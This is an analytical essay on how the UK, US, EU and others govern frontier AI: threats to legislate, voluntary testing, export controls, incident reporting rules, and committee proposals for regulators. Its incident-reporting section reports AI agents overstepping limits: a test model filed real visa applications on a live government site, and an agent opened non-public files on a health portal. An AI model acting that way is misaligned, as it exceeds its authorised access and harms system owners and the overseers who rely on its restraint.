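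On 12 October Narayan made the clearest threat so far in a speech at Imperial College London. "We will use every power at our disposal," he said. "We will legislate wherever necessary." He told developers not to release a system if they could not adequately control its risks. Infosecurity Magazine reports that he also announced changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill to deal with loss of control and AI-powered attacks, including ways to report and review serious incidents.

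In ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, Nuala Polo, who leads the Ada Lovelace Institute's work on British policy, objected that the speech contained "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". Ministers would consider stronger protections, explore changes to the bill and give details later. Even incident reporting might apply only to the operators of essential services that an AI system had attacked, not to the system's developer.

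Her objection describes the speech accurately, and it matters for the model. The phrase "wherever necessary" doesn't specify what a developer would have to do to make a law necessary. If AISI asked for two more weeks with a model and the developer said no, neither side could tell from Narayan's words whether the refusal made a law necessary. Schelling's point about threats without an objective trigger applies here, since a minister who would rather not legislate can always decide that a law is not yet necessary.

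The speech did have one advantage over the earlier promises. The cyber bill was already before the House of Lords, so ministers could add a clause to it within months instead of waiting for another King's Speech. The clause they proposed that month could give L some substance, but only for developers whose models run in essential services.

Other signs made regulation seem less likely. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* reports that the government had recently rejected a "kill switch", a way to shut down a model in an emergency. The only bill aimed directly at the most dangerous systems came from a Labour backbencher, Alex Sobel, who wanted to prohibit superintelligence. Backbenchers' bills rarely become law without government support.

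Ministers could make the threat more believable without passing a law. They could publish a draft bill on frontier AI and commit to introducing it if, for example, a developer launched a frontier model in Britain without first giving AISI 14 days to test it. Developers would then know both q's trigger and the likely size of L. A British government with a Commons majority can pass an urgent bill quickly, so companies would have little reason to doubt its ability to follow through. The promise would be credible because ministers would lose some freedom to back down, since they would look weak if the trigger came and they did nothing.

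### American power behind voluntary terms

American developers have had less to fear from new federal laws than from how the president can use existing ones. The first large example was Biden's executive order of October 2023, which used the Defense Production Act to require developers of the most powerful models, generally those trained with more than 10^26 operations, to report their training plans, model weight protections and red-teaming results to the Commerce Department. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly.

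The order gave officials information but no power to delay a release. It still changed the terms of the voluntary commitments that companies had made three months earlier, because a company that withheld its test results could now break a legal duty. Trump revoked the order in January 2025, ending the duty after less than 15 months and before the department had finished the quarterly rule. The revocation left the Defense Production Act in place, so a later president could try to use it again as long as Congress keeps it in force.

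In the spring of 2026 the administration began to rebuild part of what it had removed. Anthropic had announced Mythos, a model with an unusual ability to find security flaws, and senior officials had warned bank executives about it. The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch Trump sign an order on 21 May that would set up voluntary reviews before release. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that Trump called off the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way. David Sacks, his former AI adviser, had phoned him that morning and reportedly warned that a voluntary review could harden into a licensing system.

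Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June without a ceremony. It gave the government up to 30 days with a model, while the earlier draft had proposed 90. Mark Warner, a Democratic senator, supported the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled" (O'Brien, 2026, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*).

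The order's text ruled out licensing, so developers could refuse a review without facing a compulsory one, at least under the same order. On paper, q was close to zero. Within weeks, however, the government showed that it had other ways to penalise a company. Forlini (2026) reports in *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* that the June export controls on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 effectively took both models off the market until Anthropic had worked with officials to strengthen their security.

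Losing two flagship products, even briefly, does a company serious harm. Other companies then worked with the government before their own launches. OpenAI did so before releasing GPT-5.6 on 9 July, and Google said on 21 July that it had given officials early access to a cyber security model. The timing is consistent with the restriction having frightened them, but doesn't prove it. Several developers already had testing agreements with the Commerce Department, and Google had its own reasons to let the government check a cyber security tool.

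The framework that the June order called for was due on 1 August. Three days later officials went through a draft with Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller companies, and Forlini learned that the White House had no plans to publish it. Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a think tank, objected to governing such an important technology through "secret, voluntary rules".

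Secrecy doesn't necessarily weaken a threat, because only the companies under threat have to know about it. But it stops outsiders from checking whether officials treat every company alike, and it leaves a developer that wasn't part of the talks unsure which of its models qualify for review.

### Real power without stable rules

Frazier and Rozenshtein objected to this way of governing even before the export restriction. They argue that cancelling the May order left the government involved in AI, with officials getting access through private channels on terms they set case by case. Dean Ball, another former White House adviser, called this arrangement "opaque and essentially lawless". Frazier and Rozenshtein expect a government without a settled procedure to overreact when a serious attack comes. They think only Congress can provide stability while policy depends on "whomever the president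 happened to talk to last".

The compliance model gives a further reason to want rules. A threat works when a company that refuses to cooperate fares worse than one that cooperates. Anthropic had an agreement with the government's testing centre, but its models still came under export controls. If developers conclude that cooperation offers little protection, q falls even though L is enormous. They might then spend money on lobbying the president instead of on safety.

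Officials had a security reason for the restriction, and they lifted it after Anthropic made improvements. On that reading, companies learned a useful lesson from the episode, which was to fix their safeguards before launch. But Anthropic was also in a legal fight with the administration over a Pentagon contract. When Trump signed the June order, Juan Londoño of the libertarian Cato Institute had warned that officials could use its vague terms against companies they were quarrelling with, and named Anthropic as an example. A published standard for when a flaw justifies a restriction would let outsiders judge whether the quarrel had played any part.

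The administration defends the light formal rules on grounds of speed and freedom. Trump said he wanted nothing to get in the way of America's lead over China. When he signed the June order, the White House insisted that it was not overseeing all new models, because such overreach would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation". This defense has some merit, since a 90-day review would be a heavy burden in an industry where, as Frazier and Rozenshtein acknowledge, companies once released six models in three months. A voluntary process is also easier to change when it turns out to test for the wrong things.

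Speed is another argument for relying on broad existing powers. Officials restricted Anthropic's models within weeks of learning about a specific flaw, whereas Congress had still not passed a frontier AI law. The case for secrecy is much weaker. National security might justify hiding the test questions, since attackers could learn from them, but it is hard to see why it would require hiding which companies are eligible, how long a review takes or how to appeal. The White House gave Forlini no clear reason for keeping those details private.

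### The chance of a law from Congress

Members of Congress have proposed bills that would make the threat more specific. The FRONTIER Act would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development if there were an "imminent catastrophic risk", and companies that disobeyed could face civil or criminal penalties, according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). Another bill, from a Democrat and a Republican, would require developers to maintain a working way to shut down their systems.

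The elections of November 2026 made such bills more likely to pass, though not necessarily to become law. Wiblin, in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster*, gives the Democrats at least 250 seats in the House and 56 in the Senate. With 56, they would need four Republican senators to reach the 60 votes that most bills require. Overriding a veto by Trump takes 290 votes in the House and 67 in the Senate, so with 250 and 56 seats they would need 40 House Republicans and 11 Republican senators.

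Wiblin thinks some measures could win that much support, such as requiring companies to protect their model weights, report incidents to Congress or shield employees who raise concerns. He expects stronger rules to be much harder to pass without weakening them. For a developer deciding whether to cooperate now, the stronger bills would cost more than the popular ones (a larger L), but refusing is less likely to provoke them (a smaller q). If a strict law would cost the developer 60, a 5% chance of provoking it would be just enough to justify a compliance cost of 3. For a milder law costing 6, the chance would have to be 50%.

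## What statutory powers add, and where laws are weak too

A developer deciding whether to cooperate needs to know what a future law would let officials do, and British MPs have been fairly specific about this. In *Guardrails for growth* (18 November 2026), the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee praised AISI but concluded that voluntary cooperation cannot guarantee access to new models, disclosure of incidents, or action when AISI and a company disagree about a model's safety.

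The committee listed ten gaps in the British framework. Officials have no statutory right to examine models and no power to require independent checks on safety claims or halt a deployment. Developers do not have to produce evidence of safety before a release or report incidents. They also face too few controls on how they train models and use them internally, and too few safeguards when they publish weights, which nobody can recall. Ministers have not defined which harms and risks are unacceptable, people harmed by AI lack good routes to redress, and whistleblowers lack protection.

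A new power is worth having if it gets officials something that companies would not have given them anyway. Companies already do a lot voluntarily to fill some of these gaps, but almost nothing to fill others.

### Information and access

Developers publish long technical documents about their models, and AISI sees some material that the public does not. A legal power to demand information matters when a company would rather not answer officials' questions. The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission require documents about general-purpose models and fine companies that withhold them or give misleading answers. The Commission can use this power by sending little more than a letter, and the documents can cover things that a test of the model would miss, such as what the company's safety staff advised before a release.

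Britain has such powers only in particular fields. The Information Commissioner's Office, for example, regulates data protection and can demand to know how a company handles personal data. After the hacking incidents of summer 2026, it said it was in regular contact with OpenAI and Anthropic, according to ITPro's *Reports*. But it could not easily use its data protection power to find out whether a model can escape its operators' control.

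Voluntary access to models has mostly worked well. According to Westminster Brief, AISI had tested more than 30 models by October 2025. IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow* reports that Narayan, the AI minister, said in August 2026 that Britain was the only country outside the United States with access to almost every frontier model from the major Western companies. A few weeks later, however, Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without an AISI test.

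An access power would therefore make little difference except in unusual circumstances, and even then Britain would have limited reach over foreign developers. It would also apply to new companies that had never signed an agreement. It would add least for Chinese developers that publish their weights and do no business in Britain. AISI can download their models without such a power, but only after they are released to everyone.

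The EU's access power is limited. The Commission can evaluate a model when documents leave doubt about whether a company has complied, or when it is investigating a serious risk across the EU. The act does not require the Commission to test each model before release, so European officials can have a legal right of access and still first see a model on launch day. Britain's Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, wants a stronger power. Ludlam, Beard and O'Connor (2026), in *AI & Human Rights*, summarise its proposal for a statutory body that could test systems before they reach the market and withdraw risky ones.

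### Outside verification

Developers told the business committee that they would not release unsafe models. But MPs also heard that companies use different safety thresholds and decide for themselves whether they have met them, according to the Society for Computers & Law. A company could therefore keep its word and still release a model as dangerous as one that another company withholds.

Company-appointed auditors, like those under the White House Accord, may catch mistakes in how a company applies its own threshold. A statute could also specify who is qualified to audit, what they must see and who receives the report. The committee wants developers of designated high-risk systems to support their safety claims with evidence and give independent evaluators meaningful access. A material change in a system's abilities, safeguards or use would require a new assessment, so a developer could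 not pass an audit and later remove a filter without being reassessed.

Many people in the industry accept the principle. IBTimes UK reports that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, included testing, auditing and independent evaluators in the principles for AI legislation he published in November 2026. Burnham told MPs that independent experts could work inside the AI companies, according to Byrne's transcript. The harder question is who should choose them. Ball, in *No to laissez-faire on AI, yes to a light touch*, argues that private organisations can do much of the work of verifying safety claims. He opposes a licensing body because AI's risks are too varied for one agency and because both the industry and its opponents would try to capture it. A government could meet part of his objection by accrediting private auditors without licensing models.

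Financial auditing already works roughly like this, and it doesn't always prevent harm. KPMG approved the accounts of Carillion, a British construction firm, ten months before the company collapsed in January 2018. In 2023, the accounting regulator fined KPMG £21 million for its work on Carillion. The fine may have made other auditors more careful, but it came far too late for Carillion's creditors. An AI auditor who wrongly cleared a model for publication could do damage that is even harder to reverse.

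### Incident reports and 84 days in Australia

Companies do report some incidents without a legal duty. In October 2026 Anthropic disclosed that a model it was testing had filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a live State Department website. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) explains that the model was supposed to complete a practice version of a government form, but found the real one when the practice version failed to load. The department processed none of the applications. Anthropic told the government about them itself, but the model had filed them in May and August, so the disclosure came months after the first filings.

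The White House's AI task force responded that developers must disclose incidents immediately, and it put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. Three federal agencies then published guidance on preparing for and responding to incidents. Because the guidance is voluntary, a company that did not disclose an incident would risk displeasing the president but would not necessarily be penalised.

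A case in Australia helps show what a legal reporting deadline would change. On 18 June 2026, an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on an Australian government health portal. OpenAI learned of this in August, and the government, which had copied Britain's voluntary approach to AI safety, learned of it on 10 September, 84 days after the event.

Depending on the date in August, OpenAI took 44 to 74 days to find out, and the government found out 10 to 40 days later. The table applies several rules to these dates, on the assumption that each rule covered the incident, that OpenAI would have used all the time allowed, and that the report went to Australia.

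| Rule | Days from the event to the report |
|---|---|
| No deadline (what happened) | 84 |
| Report within 15 days of discovery | 59 to 89 |
| Report within 72 hours of discovery | 47 to 77 |
| Report within 24 hours of discovery | 45 to 75 |
| Check agents' activity every week, and report within 72 hours of discovery | Up to 10 |

A deadline that starts when the company discovers an incident could have shortened only the second interval. A 15-day limit might not have shortened even that, because it would have expired after 10 September if OpenAI found the intrusion at the end of August. Even a 24-hour limit would have left the Australian government uninformed for more than six weeks. Used alone, such a deadline may also discourage companies from looking hard for incidents, because they have to report only those they find.

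More than half of the delay came before OpenAI knew what its agent had done. To shorten that part, a law would have to make developers record what their agents do on outside systems and check the records regularly. The ten-day figure in the table assumes that the weekly check works, which is optimistic when a company runs thousands of agents. A duty on the portal's operator would have helped only if the operator had noticed the intrusion, and the victims in the Indian cases had not noticed theirs.

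*Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*, a policy brief from the research organisation GovAI, recommends that laws specify what data developers must preserve. It also calls for more reliable ways to trace an AI agent to its developer, so that someone who finds unexplained agent activity in their server logs could ask the right company about it.

Existing reporting laws might not have covered the Australian incident. California gives large developers 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. But its definition mainly covers deaths, injuries and catastrophic risks, and GovAI notes that Californian officials said even the July attack on Hugging Face did not meet the threshold. An agent that only read some files would probably not meet it either. Any report would go to California's emergency office, which has no general duty to pass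 it to Canberra.

OpenAI did notify the EU about Hugging Face, but EU law does not require an independent investigation after such a report or require developers to routinely share the lessons with one another. GovAI recommends both, along with mandatory reports of near misses and of incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends testing "safe harbour" arrangements, which protect companies that report early and candidly. The business committee also wants mandatory reporting to include near misses.

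GovAI also observes that the public learned of the recent incidents from researchers, AI companies, hacked companies and government evaluators, even though several jurisdictions already had reporting laws. That is a poor result for those laws. A statute with a wider definition would probably do better, but officials would have more reports to read.

### The power to stop a model

Officials who find a serious problem can currently try to persuade a developer to wait. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* points out that regulators in Britain have no power to prevent a release. The business committee has proposed a regulator that could pause high-risk training and testing, delay or prohibit deployment, and suspend a service whose risks nobody could control.

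How well this would work depends on where the model is. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off British customers in minutes if a regulator orders it to. An order to pause training would have much less effect in Britain, because most frontier training takes place elsewhere. For an open-weight model, a power to stop is useful only before release, which is why the committee treats irreversible releases as a separate gap.

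Mondaq argues that the "kill switch" the British government rejected could work only with international agreement on when and how to use it. That is right for a model running in many countries at once, but it overstates the problem for a hosted service. Britain would not need a treaty to make a developer stop serving British users, though people elsewhere could still use the model against British targets.

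A power to stop also needs a defined limit on risk. The committee wants ministers to decide which risks society should accept, AISI to supply the technical evidence, and the regulator to enforce the result. Elected politicians should make that choice, but they may prefer to leave the limit vague because any precise number will upset either developers or safety campaigners. The regulator would then have to define an unacceptable risk during a dispute over a particular model, with the developer's lawyers ready to challenge the definition in court.

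Stopping a model already in use is also likely to be much more disruptive than delaying a new one, because hospitals and banks may depend on it by then. A regulator that can act only after deployment will often face the same difficulty as the government in the flood plain example once the houses were built.

### Why the committee wants a separate regulator

The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next parliamentary session, with its powers going to a new regulator, not to AISI. The Tony Blair Institute had earlier reached a similar view. It proposed making AISI a technical body at arm's length from ministers, which would develop tests and support outside assessors but not regulate anyone.

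ControlAI, a campaign group concerned with superintelligence, has instead proposed turning AISI into the regulator, with the power to license frontier developers above set levels of computing power and general ability. The practical advantage is that AISI already has the evaluators, the secure computers and the companies' attention. A new body would start with none of these and might have to recruit from AISI, because Britain has too few frontier model experts to staff two institutions easily.

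One argument for keeping AISI's scientists separate from the regulator is that companies are more candid with a body that cannot punish them. Another is that a regulator that has approved a model has an interest in believing the approval was right. If AISI licensed a model and its scientists later found a dangerous flaw in it, publishing the finding would embarrass their own institution. Scientists at a separate body would have less to lose by publishing it.

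Separating AISI from the regulator would keep companies candid only if the law limited what AISI passes on. If AISI handed over every worrying result, companies would soon treat it as the regulator's investigative branch. The regulator would still need some results, because otherwise it would have to repeat AISI's tests or make decisions without them. The American aviation scheme deals with this by removing pilots' names from reports, but removing companies' names would hide little in an industry with so few leading developers.

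A workable compromise might let AISI keep ordinary research findings confidential for a time while requiring it to report severe, uncorrected risks immediately. Developers would know in advance which findings could lead to an order. They might still show AISI a little less than they do now, and the government would have to decide whether the power to act was worth that loss.

### The objections, and how the committee answers them

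Technology companies worry that heavy regulation would discourage innovation and investment. Developers update their models constantly, as Ludlam and colleagues note, so a law that treated every update as a new product could impose a large burden. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK* adds that rich companies can more easily afford expensive independent tests. OpenAI's proposals would apply mandatory rules only to the biggest developers. That would spare small firms but could discourage medium-sized ones from growing past the threshold.

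The committee answers that Britain will gain from AI only if people trust it. It cites OECD estimates that AI could add 0.4 to 1.3 percentage points a year to British labour productivity growth. The committee calculates that the upper estimate would make the economy £400 billion larger after ten years. It expects safeguards to make businesses, particularly small ones, more confident about adopting AI, and thinks Britain could export its skill in testing.

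However, the £400 billion is an estimate of what AI could be worth, not of what regulation would add. To answer the objection fully, the committee would need evidence that firms are holding back because they distrust frontier models and that a new regulator would reassure them. A small firm may have more ordinary reasons for holding back, such as cost or a lack of skilled staff. The stronger economic argument is probably that regulation could help avoid losses, since one severe accident could set back adoption by years.

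Others object that it is too early to write detailed rules, because the technology changes quickly and an act takes a long time to draft and bring into force. The committee accepts that regulation will have to become more flexible. It also proposes reassessing a system when it materially changes, which should remain useful for longer than a fixed limit on training computation. But flexibility weakens an act on the test of content. The more an act leaves to later guidance, the less developers and voters can know about what it requires, and the more easily ministers can weaken it without a vote.

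The last major objection is that a British law would have little effect on companies based abroad. The committee answers that international cooperation should reinforce domestic safeguards and must not delay them. It asks ministers to publish their objectives for the G20 presidency within three months, with named ministers and milestones, and to assess options for a treaty.

National rules can sometimes have effects beyond the country's legal jurisdiction. Computer Weekly's *Transnational AI regulation needed to protect human rights in the UK* reports that Meta told the human rights committee it does not build separate AI models for different countries. Such a company might correct a flaw everywhere if one important market required it. But it might instead leave a small market, so the effect would be stronger if a group of countries required the correction than if Britain did so alone.

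Governments normally have two months to answer a select committee's report, so ministers had until January 2027. The nearest thing to a response in the meantime was Burnham's statement of 30 November. Byrne, the committee's chair, told him that his principles echoed many of the committee's. The two sets do overlap on incident reporting, independent checks and human control, but Burnham proposed no regulator and no legal power to stop a model.

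The government's position has changed, but not steadily. Westminster Brief records that in April 2026 Narayan answered a question about compulsory safety assessments by restating the point-of-use policy. By August he was willing to consider compulsory tests before deployment. In October senior officials admitted to MPs that the government had not decided how or when to act, according to Byrne's statement in the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026).

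### How much existing laws deliver

Several jurisdictions have already passed laws that affect frontier developers. The strength of these laws varies enormously.

| Law | Main duty | Officials' powers | Maximum penalty | Start | Early use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report serious incidents | Demand information, evaluate models, restrict or recall them | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Duties from August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face attack |
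| South Korea's AI Basic Act | Manage the risks of models above a computing threshold | Investigate and order corrections | 30 million won (about $20,000) | 22 January 2026 | Fines suspended for at least a year |
| Japan's AI Promotion Act | Cooperate with government policy | Investigate, advise and guide | None | September 2025 | Government adopted a national AI plan in December 2025 |
| California's SB 53 | Publish a safety framework; report critical incidents | Attorney general can sue | $1 million per violation | 1 January 2026 | Officials judged the Hugging Face attack below the reporting threshold |
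| New York's RAISE Act | Publish a safety framework; report incidents within 72 hours | Attorney general can sue; a new state office oversees developers | $1 million, then $3 million for repeat violations | 1 January 2027 | Not yet in force |

Illinois has passed laws on particular uses of AI, including an August 2025 ban on AI therapy with fines of up to $10,000. Such a law can protect patients, but officials do not learn from it what an unreleased frontier model can do.

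The penalties matter because a company will compare them with the cost of complying. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer has $10 billion in annual revenue and that meeting a legal duty would delay a launch and cost it $50 million. The EU could fine it up to $300 million, so on money alone it would comply if it thought the chance of a maximum fine was above one in six. A Korean fine of $20,000 would not change its decision even if it were certain. A company may also obey because it dislikes being seen to break the law, but with a fine that small, reputation would be almost its only reason to comply.

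California's penalty looks small on the same scale, though it may be large enough for what the law demands, because publishing a framework costs far less than delaying a launch. The act turned the central promise of the Seoul summit into a duty for the largest developers, and the state can seek a penalty if a company does not follow its own framework. But each company writes that framework and can change it as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons. The law would not have stopped Anthropic from dropping its promise to pause. Legislators also considered requiring outside audits but removed that requirement before passing the bill.

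Japan's law is closer to the voluntary strategies than to the EU's act. In January 2026 the Japanese government asked X to improve the safeguards on its chatbot, Grok, which had been producing sexualised images of real people. X restricted the feature that month, but regulators with the power to fine it, including Ofcom in Britain, were investigating at the same time, so the Japanese request may have had little to do with the change. The existence of a statute is therefore a poor measure of credibility. Britain had stronger legal powers over X than Japan did, through its online safety law, even though only Japan has an AI act.

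Europe has the widest powers in the table, but the Commission has had them for only a few months. It must give a company its preliminary findings and a chance to reply before it can impose a fine, so a lack of fines in 2026 would be weak evidence that it is unwilling to impose them. Developers also have until August 2027 to make models that were on the market before August 2025 comply. The first strong evidence will come when a leading developer refuses a request and the Commission has to decide whether to impose a large fine and risk a dispute with the US government.

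Legislators can also postpone a statute's requirements. An amendment to the AI Act took effect on 27 July 2026 and moved many of its rules for high-risk uses, such as hiring, from August 2026 to December 2027. This favoured companies that had waited over those that had spent money preparing for the earlier date. The amendment did not delay the Commission's powers over general-purpose models, but developers could reasonably conclude that other deadlines might move too. The delay was at least public, and it required the agreement of the European Parliament and the member states.

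Officials also need resources to use their powers. Several British regulators told the human rights committee that their greatest obstacle was a lack of resources, not a lack of statutory powers, according to Computer Weekly. They were speaking about AI in fields where they already have powers, so their evidence does not show that a frontier regulator could manage without any. It does suggest that a bill with many new duties and a small budget would achieve less than its supporters hope.

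Secrecy can weaken a law too. California keeps individual incident reports out of its public records, partly to protect trade secrets and security. From January 2027 the state must publish an annual summary with the companies' names removed. Voters will see roughly how many serious incidents developers reported, but they will have trouble finding out whether a particular company reported late or whether the attorney general acted on it.

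## How domestic and foreign observers judge a strategy

Domestic and foreign observers may reasonably reach different verdicts on the same strategy because they see different parts of it. A British voter judging the government's AI strategy cannot read AISI's private findings or question OpenAI's engineers, while a scientist at another country's safety institute can download AISI's testing software and try it.

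| Audience | What it looks at | What it can verify | Its interest in the answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legislators | Ministers' evidence, bills, missed deadlines | Whether a legal power exists; what witnesses tell them | The opposition gains from finding gaps, while government supporters may prefer not to |
| Campaign and research groups | Harm to people, the wording of pledges, published tests | Public documents and the cases that victims bring to them | Their supporters expect them to find faults |
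| The public | News of incidents, ministers' speeches, their own use of AI | Very little beyond their own experience | They want protection, but also jobs and useful products |
| Developers | What officials ask for, and what happens to a company that refuses | What they have shared and how skilled the testers are | They prefer light duties, or duties that weigh more on rivals |
| Foreign governments | Test methods, access to models, Britain's relations with Washington | Published software and results, plus whatever AISI shares privately | They want help without giving up control over their own companies |

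Developers know best whether officials are serious, because they remember what happened the last time a developer refused to comply. They also have the strongest reason to mislead others about it. When OpenAI calls for mandatory rules, as it did in September 2026, outsiders have to separate what the company knows from what it wants. TechRadar reports that OpenAI's proposals include independent assessments and rules for when development should slow or stop, which would also bind its largest rivals.

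### The human rights committee's case for a law

The twelve members of the Joint Committee on Human Rights include Labour, Conservative and Liberal Democrat politicians and a crossbencher, who belongs to no party. In July 2025 the committee began examining whether existing law protects people's rights when organisations use AI. It received more than 70 written submissions, held ten hearings and published *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* on 14 September 2026.

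Most of the harms described in the committee's report have little to do with frontier models. Witnesses told the committee about systems that profile prisoners in ways that disproportionately affect Black and minority ethnic people, flag workers for disciplinary action without reasonable cause, and scan faces in public places without consent. AISI would not find these harms even if it tested every new model for its ability to attack computer networks. The committee was therefore judging the government's whole approach to AI, of which AISI's work is one part.

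Its argument starts with the difficulty of complaining. A worker may not know that software contributed to her dismissal, and if she finds out, her employer may be unable to explain its result. The law mainly holds the employer responsible, because it applies mostly when an organisation uses a system. The developer may be better placed to prevent the harm, but the committee found that large technology companies have far too much freedom to pass liability to their customers.

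The worker would also have trouble finding the right regulator. At least 13 British regulators have remits that touch on AI, according to Computer Weekly, and none is dedicated to it. The committee concluded from this that Britain needs an AI bill and a single independent regulator, with duties that grow with the risk a system poses.

Under the proposals described in Mondaq's *Joint Committee On Human Rights Publishes Report On The Regulation Of AI*, companies would need approval before offering or using a system with a high risk of harming human rights. The regulator could order remedies for individuals without exposing them to prohibitive costs, which would help a dismissed worker more than a fine on the developer. Illegal activities would include using subliminal techniques, inferring people's emotions, and developing systems powerful enough to evade human control.

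The committee also wants Parliament to put AISI on a statutory footing and require developers of powerful models to submit new ones to it. The business committee would instead keep AISI as a research body and give enforcement to another organisation. The human rights committee's proposed regulator would also test systems. Unless a bill divided the work clearly, a developer might have to submit the same model twice, or each body might assume that the other had examined it.

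Two objections came from people who know the present system well. Mondaq reports that the Information Commissioner's Office told the committee that AI's privacy challenges were complex but not "insurmountable under the current legislation". In June 2026 Lord Harper, a Conservative peer and former minister, opposed a single AI regulator. He wanted existing regulators to apply shared principles and balance them against their duties on growth and innovation, according to Parallel Parliament (2026).

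The information commissioner and Harper both have some interest in their answers, since a new regulator might take work from the commissioner and Harper was defending the policy of a government he had served in. Their argument is still strong where a harm falls within one field. For example, a medical regulator already knows what a dangerous diagnosis looks like, while a new AI body would have to learn. The argument is much weaker for an unreleased general-purpose model, which no particular regulator is responsible for.

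The proposed ban on uncontrollable systems has support beyond the committee. Its chair, Alex Sobel, has his own bill to prohibit superintelligence, and TechRadar reports that more than 70 MPs and peers have backed calls for a prohibition. That is about one in twenty members of the two houses, which shows organised concern but is far from a majority.

The government's reply was due by 14 November and came later that month. Ministers did not commit to an AI bill, a statutory regulator or a statutory AISI, and said they would keep the current framework under review, according to Society for Computers & Law's *This week's Tech-law round-up*. Legislators can check this kind of answer more easily than a claim about testing, because they can see whether anyone has introduced a bill without needing access to a model.

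*Rights vulnerability* (2026), by the campaign group Open Rights Group, warns that Britain risks "prioritising optics over substance" and depending on foreign private capital to the detriment of the public interest. The group wants open procurement decisions and more competition among AI suppliers. Those demands concern the AI that public bodies buy, so better pre-deployment testing would not satisfy them.

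### What surveys can show

In British polls, large majorities consistently support stricter AI rules. In September 2026 the polling firm Opinium found that 69% of UK adults wanted more regulation of AI and 6% wanted less, according to LBC's *Nearly a quarter of Brits cool AI use after 'doomsday' warnings*. In the same poll, 37% said developers of the most powerful systems should pause until there were stronger safeguards, and another 18% said they should stop altogether.

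Some of the poll's answers may reflect the several weeks of alarming news that preceded it, including an Anthropic researcher's claim that there was a greater than 10% chance AI "could kill all humans" within a decade. But support for oversight predates that news. Social Europe's *Voters Want AI Regulated for Jobs, Not Just Safety* reports that in a spring 2024 survey of 11 countries, more than four in five people in Britain favoured an independent authority to monitor and regulate generative AI, compared with about 60% in Italy and South Korea.

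Two other British surveys asked about specific legal powers. The Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute surveyed 3,513 UK residents in late 2024 for *How do people feel about AI?* (2025), and 88% thought it important for the government or regulators to have the power to stop the use of an AI product that posed a risk of serious harm to the public. In January 2025 YouGov surveyed 2,344 British adults for the campaign group ControlAI, and 87% supported a law requiring developers to prove their systems safe before release.

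Such questions are weak because they offer protection without a trade-off. Few people will oppose a power to stop a product that the question has already described as seriously harmful. Gallup, an American polling company, included a trade-off in its 2025 survey with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a think tank. It asked 3,128 American adults to choose between keeping rules for AI safety and data security, even if this slowed development, and developing AI as quickly as possible, even if this meant fewer rules. Of these, 80% chose the rules and 9% chose speed.

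Gallup's figure is more persuasive for that reason, although "more slowly" is still abstract. Respondents might answer differently if told that a useful product would arrive in Britain six months late. Their answers could also depend on how they expected AI to affect employment. In the 11-country survey, demand for strict regulation of workplace AI was highest when job losses brought firms no extra profit, and fell sharply when AI also created new jobs.

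None of these questions, as published, specified which safeguards were already law and which depended on a company's consent, so it is unclear how many respondents knew. One person might want "more regulation" of deepfakes but be content with frontier testing because she believes that AISI can already block a dangerous model. Another might give the same answer because she believes that nobody tests the models at all. The 69% includes both, so ministers cannot tell from it how many voters object to voluntary testing.

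A better question might first explain that companies currently choose whether to let government scientists test a model before release. It would then ask whether testing should stay voluntary or become a legal duty, noting that a legal duty could delay new products. The answers would better show how people judge the strategy.

Even a perfect survey would measure what people want from a strategy more than whether it works. Public opinion could still affect the government's incentives, because backing down carries a larger penalty (A in the earlier worked example) if most voters care about AI safety. But people can tell a pollster that they want a law and then vote on the health service or the cost of living, and a government that expects this has less to fear from breaking its word.

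Behaviour is slightly better evidence of how strongly people feel. Almost one in four respondents to the Opinium poll said that the warnings had made them use AI less or stop using it, as did about a third of those aged 18 to 34. These figures are self-reported, and most of the people who changed their use had only cut down. The figures give some support to the business committee's claim that distrust could hold back adoption, though lower chatbot use at home is weak evidence of what companies will buy.

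### What foreign institutes and governments do

Foreign officials rarely publish an opinion of an ally's AI policy. Their conduct is a better guide to what they think, especially when they risk or give up something. A government that shares secret test results has to trust the recipient, so sharing them is stronger evidence of confidence than praise at a summit.

Several other national safety institutes and independent evaluators, including some in the United States, use AISI's testing software, Inspect, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out. An institute that builds its tests on Inspect has to train its staff and rely on the quality of AISI's engineering, so adoption is real evidence of technical respect. But an institute can adopt Inspect without trusting the British government's promises, because the software is free, its code is public, and the institute could keep using it even if the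 government closed AISI.

Other governments have also copied AISI. Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar organisations in ten other countries, including France and Japan, and say that Britain often helped to set them up. British ministers could reasonably present this as approval of their approach, but France, South Korea and Japan also have AI laws, which suggests that a government can admire AISI and still want legislation.

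Developers' choices about access are stronger evidence, because an unreleased model is valuable and an unfavourable test can be embarrassing. OpenAI's continued cooperation after the critical Astra report suggests that it values AISI's work or sees a disadvantage in refusing. The release of Mythos 5.1 without an AISI test is harder to interpret as a judgement of AISI, because pressure from Washington may explain it.

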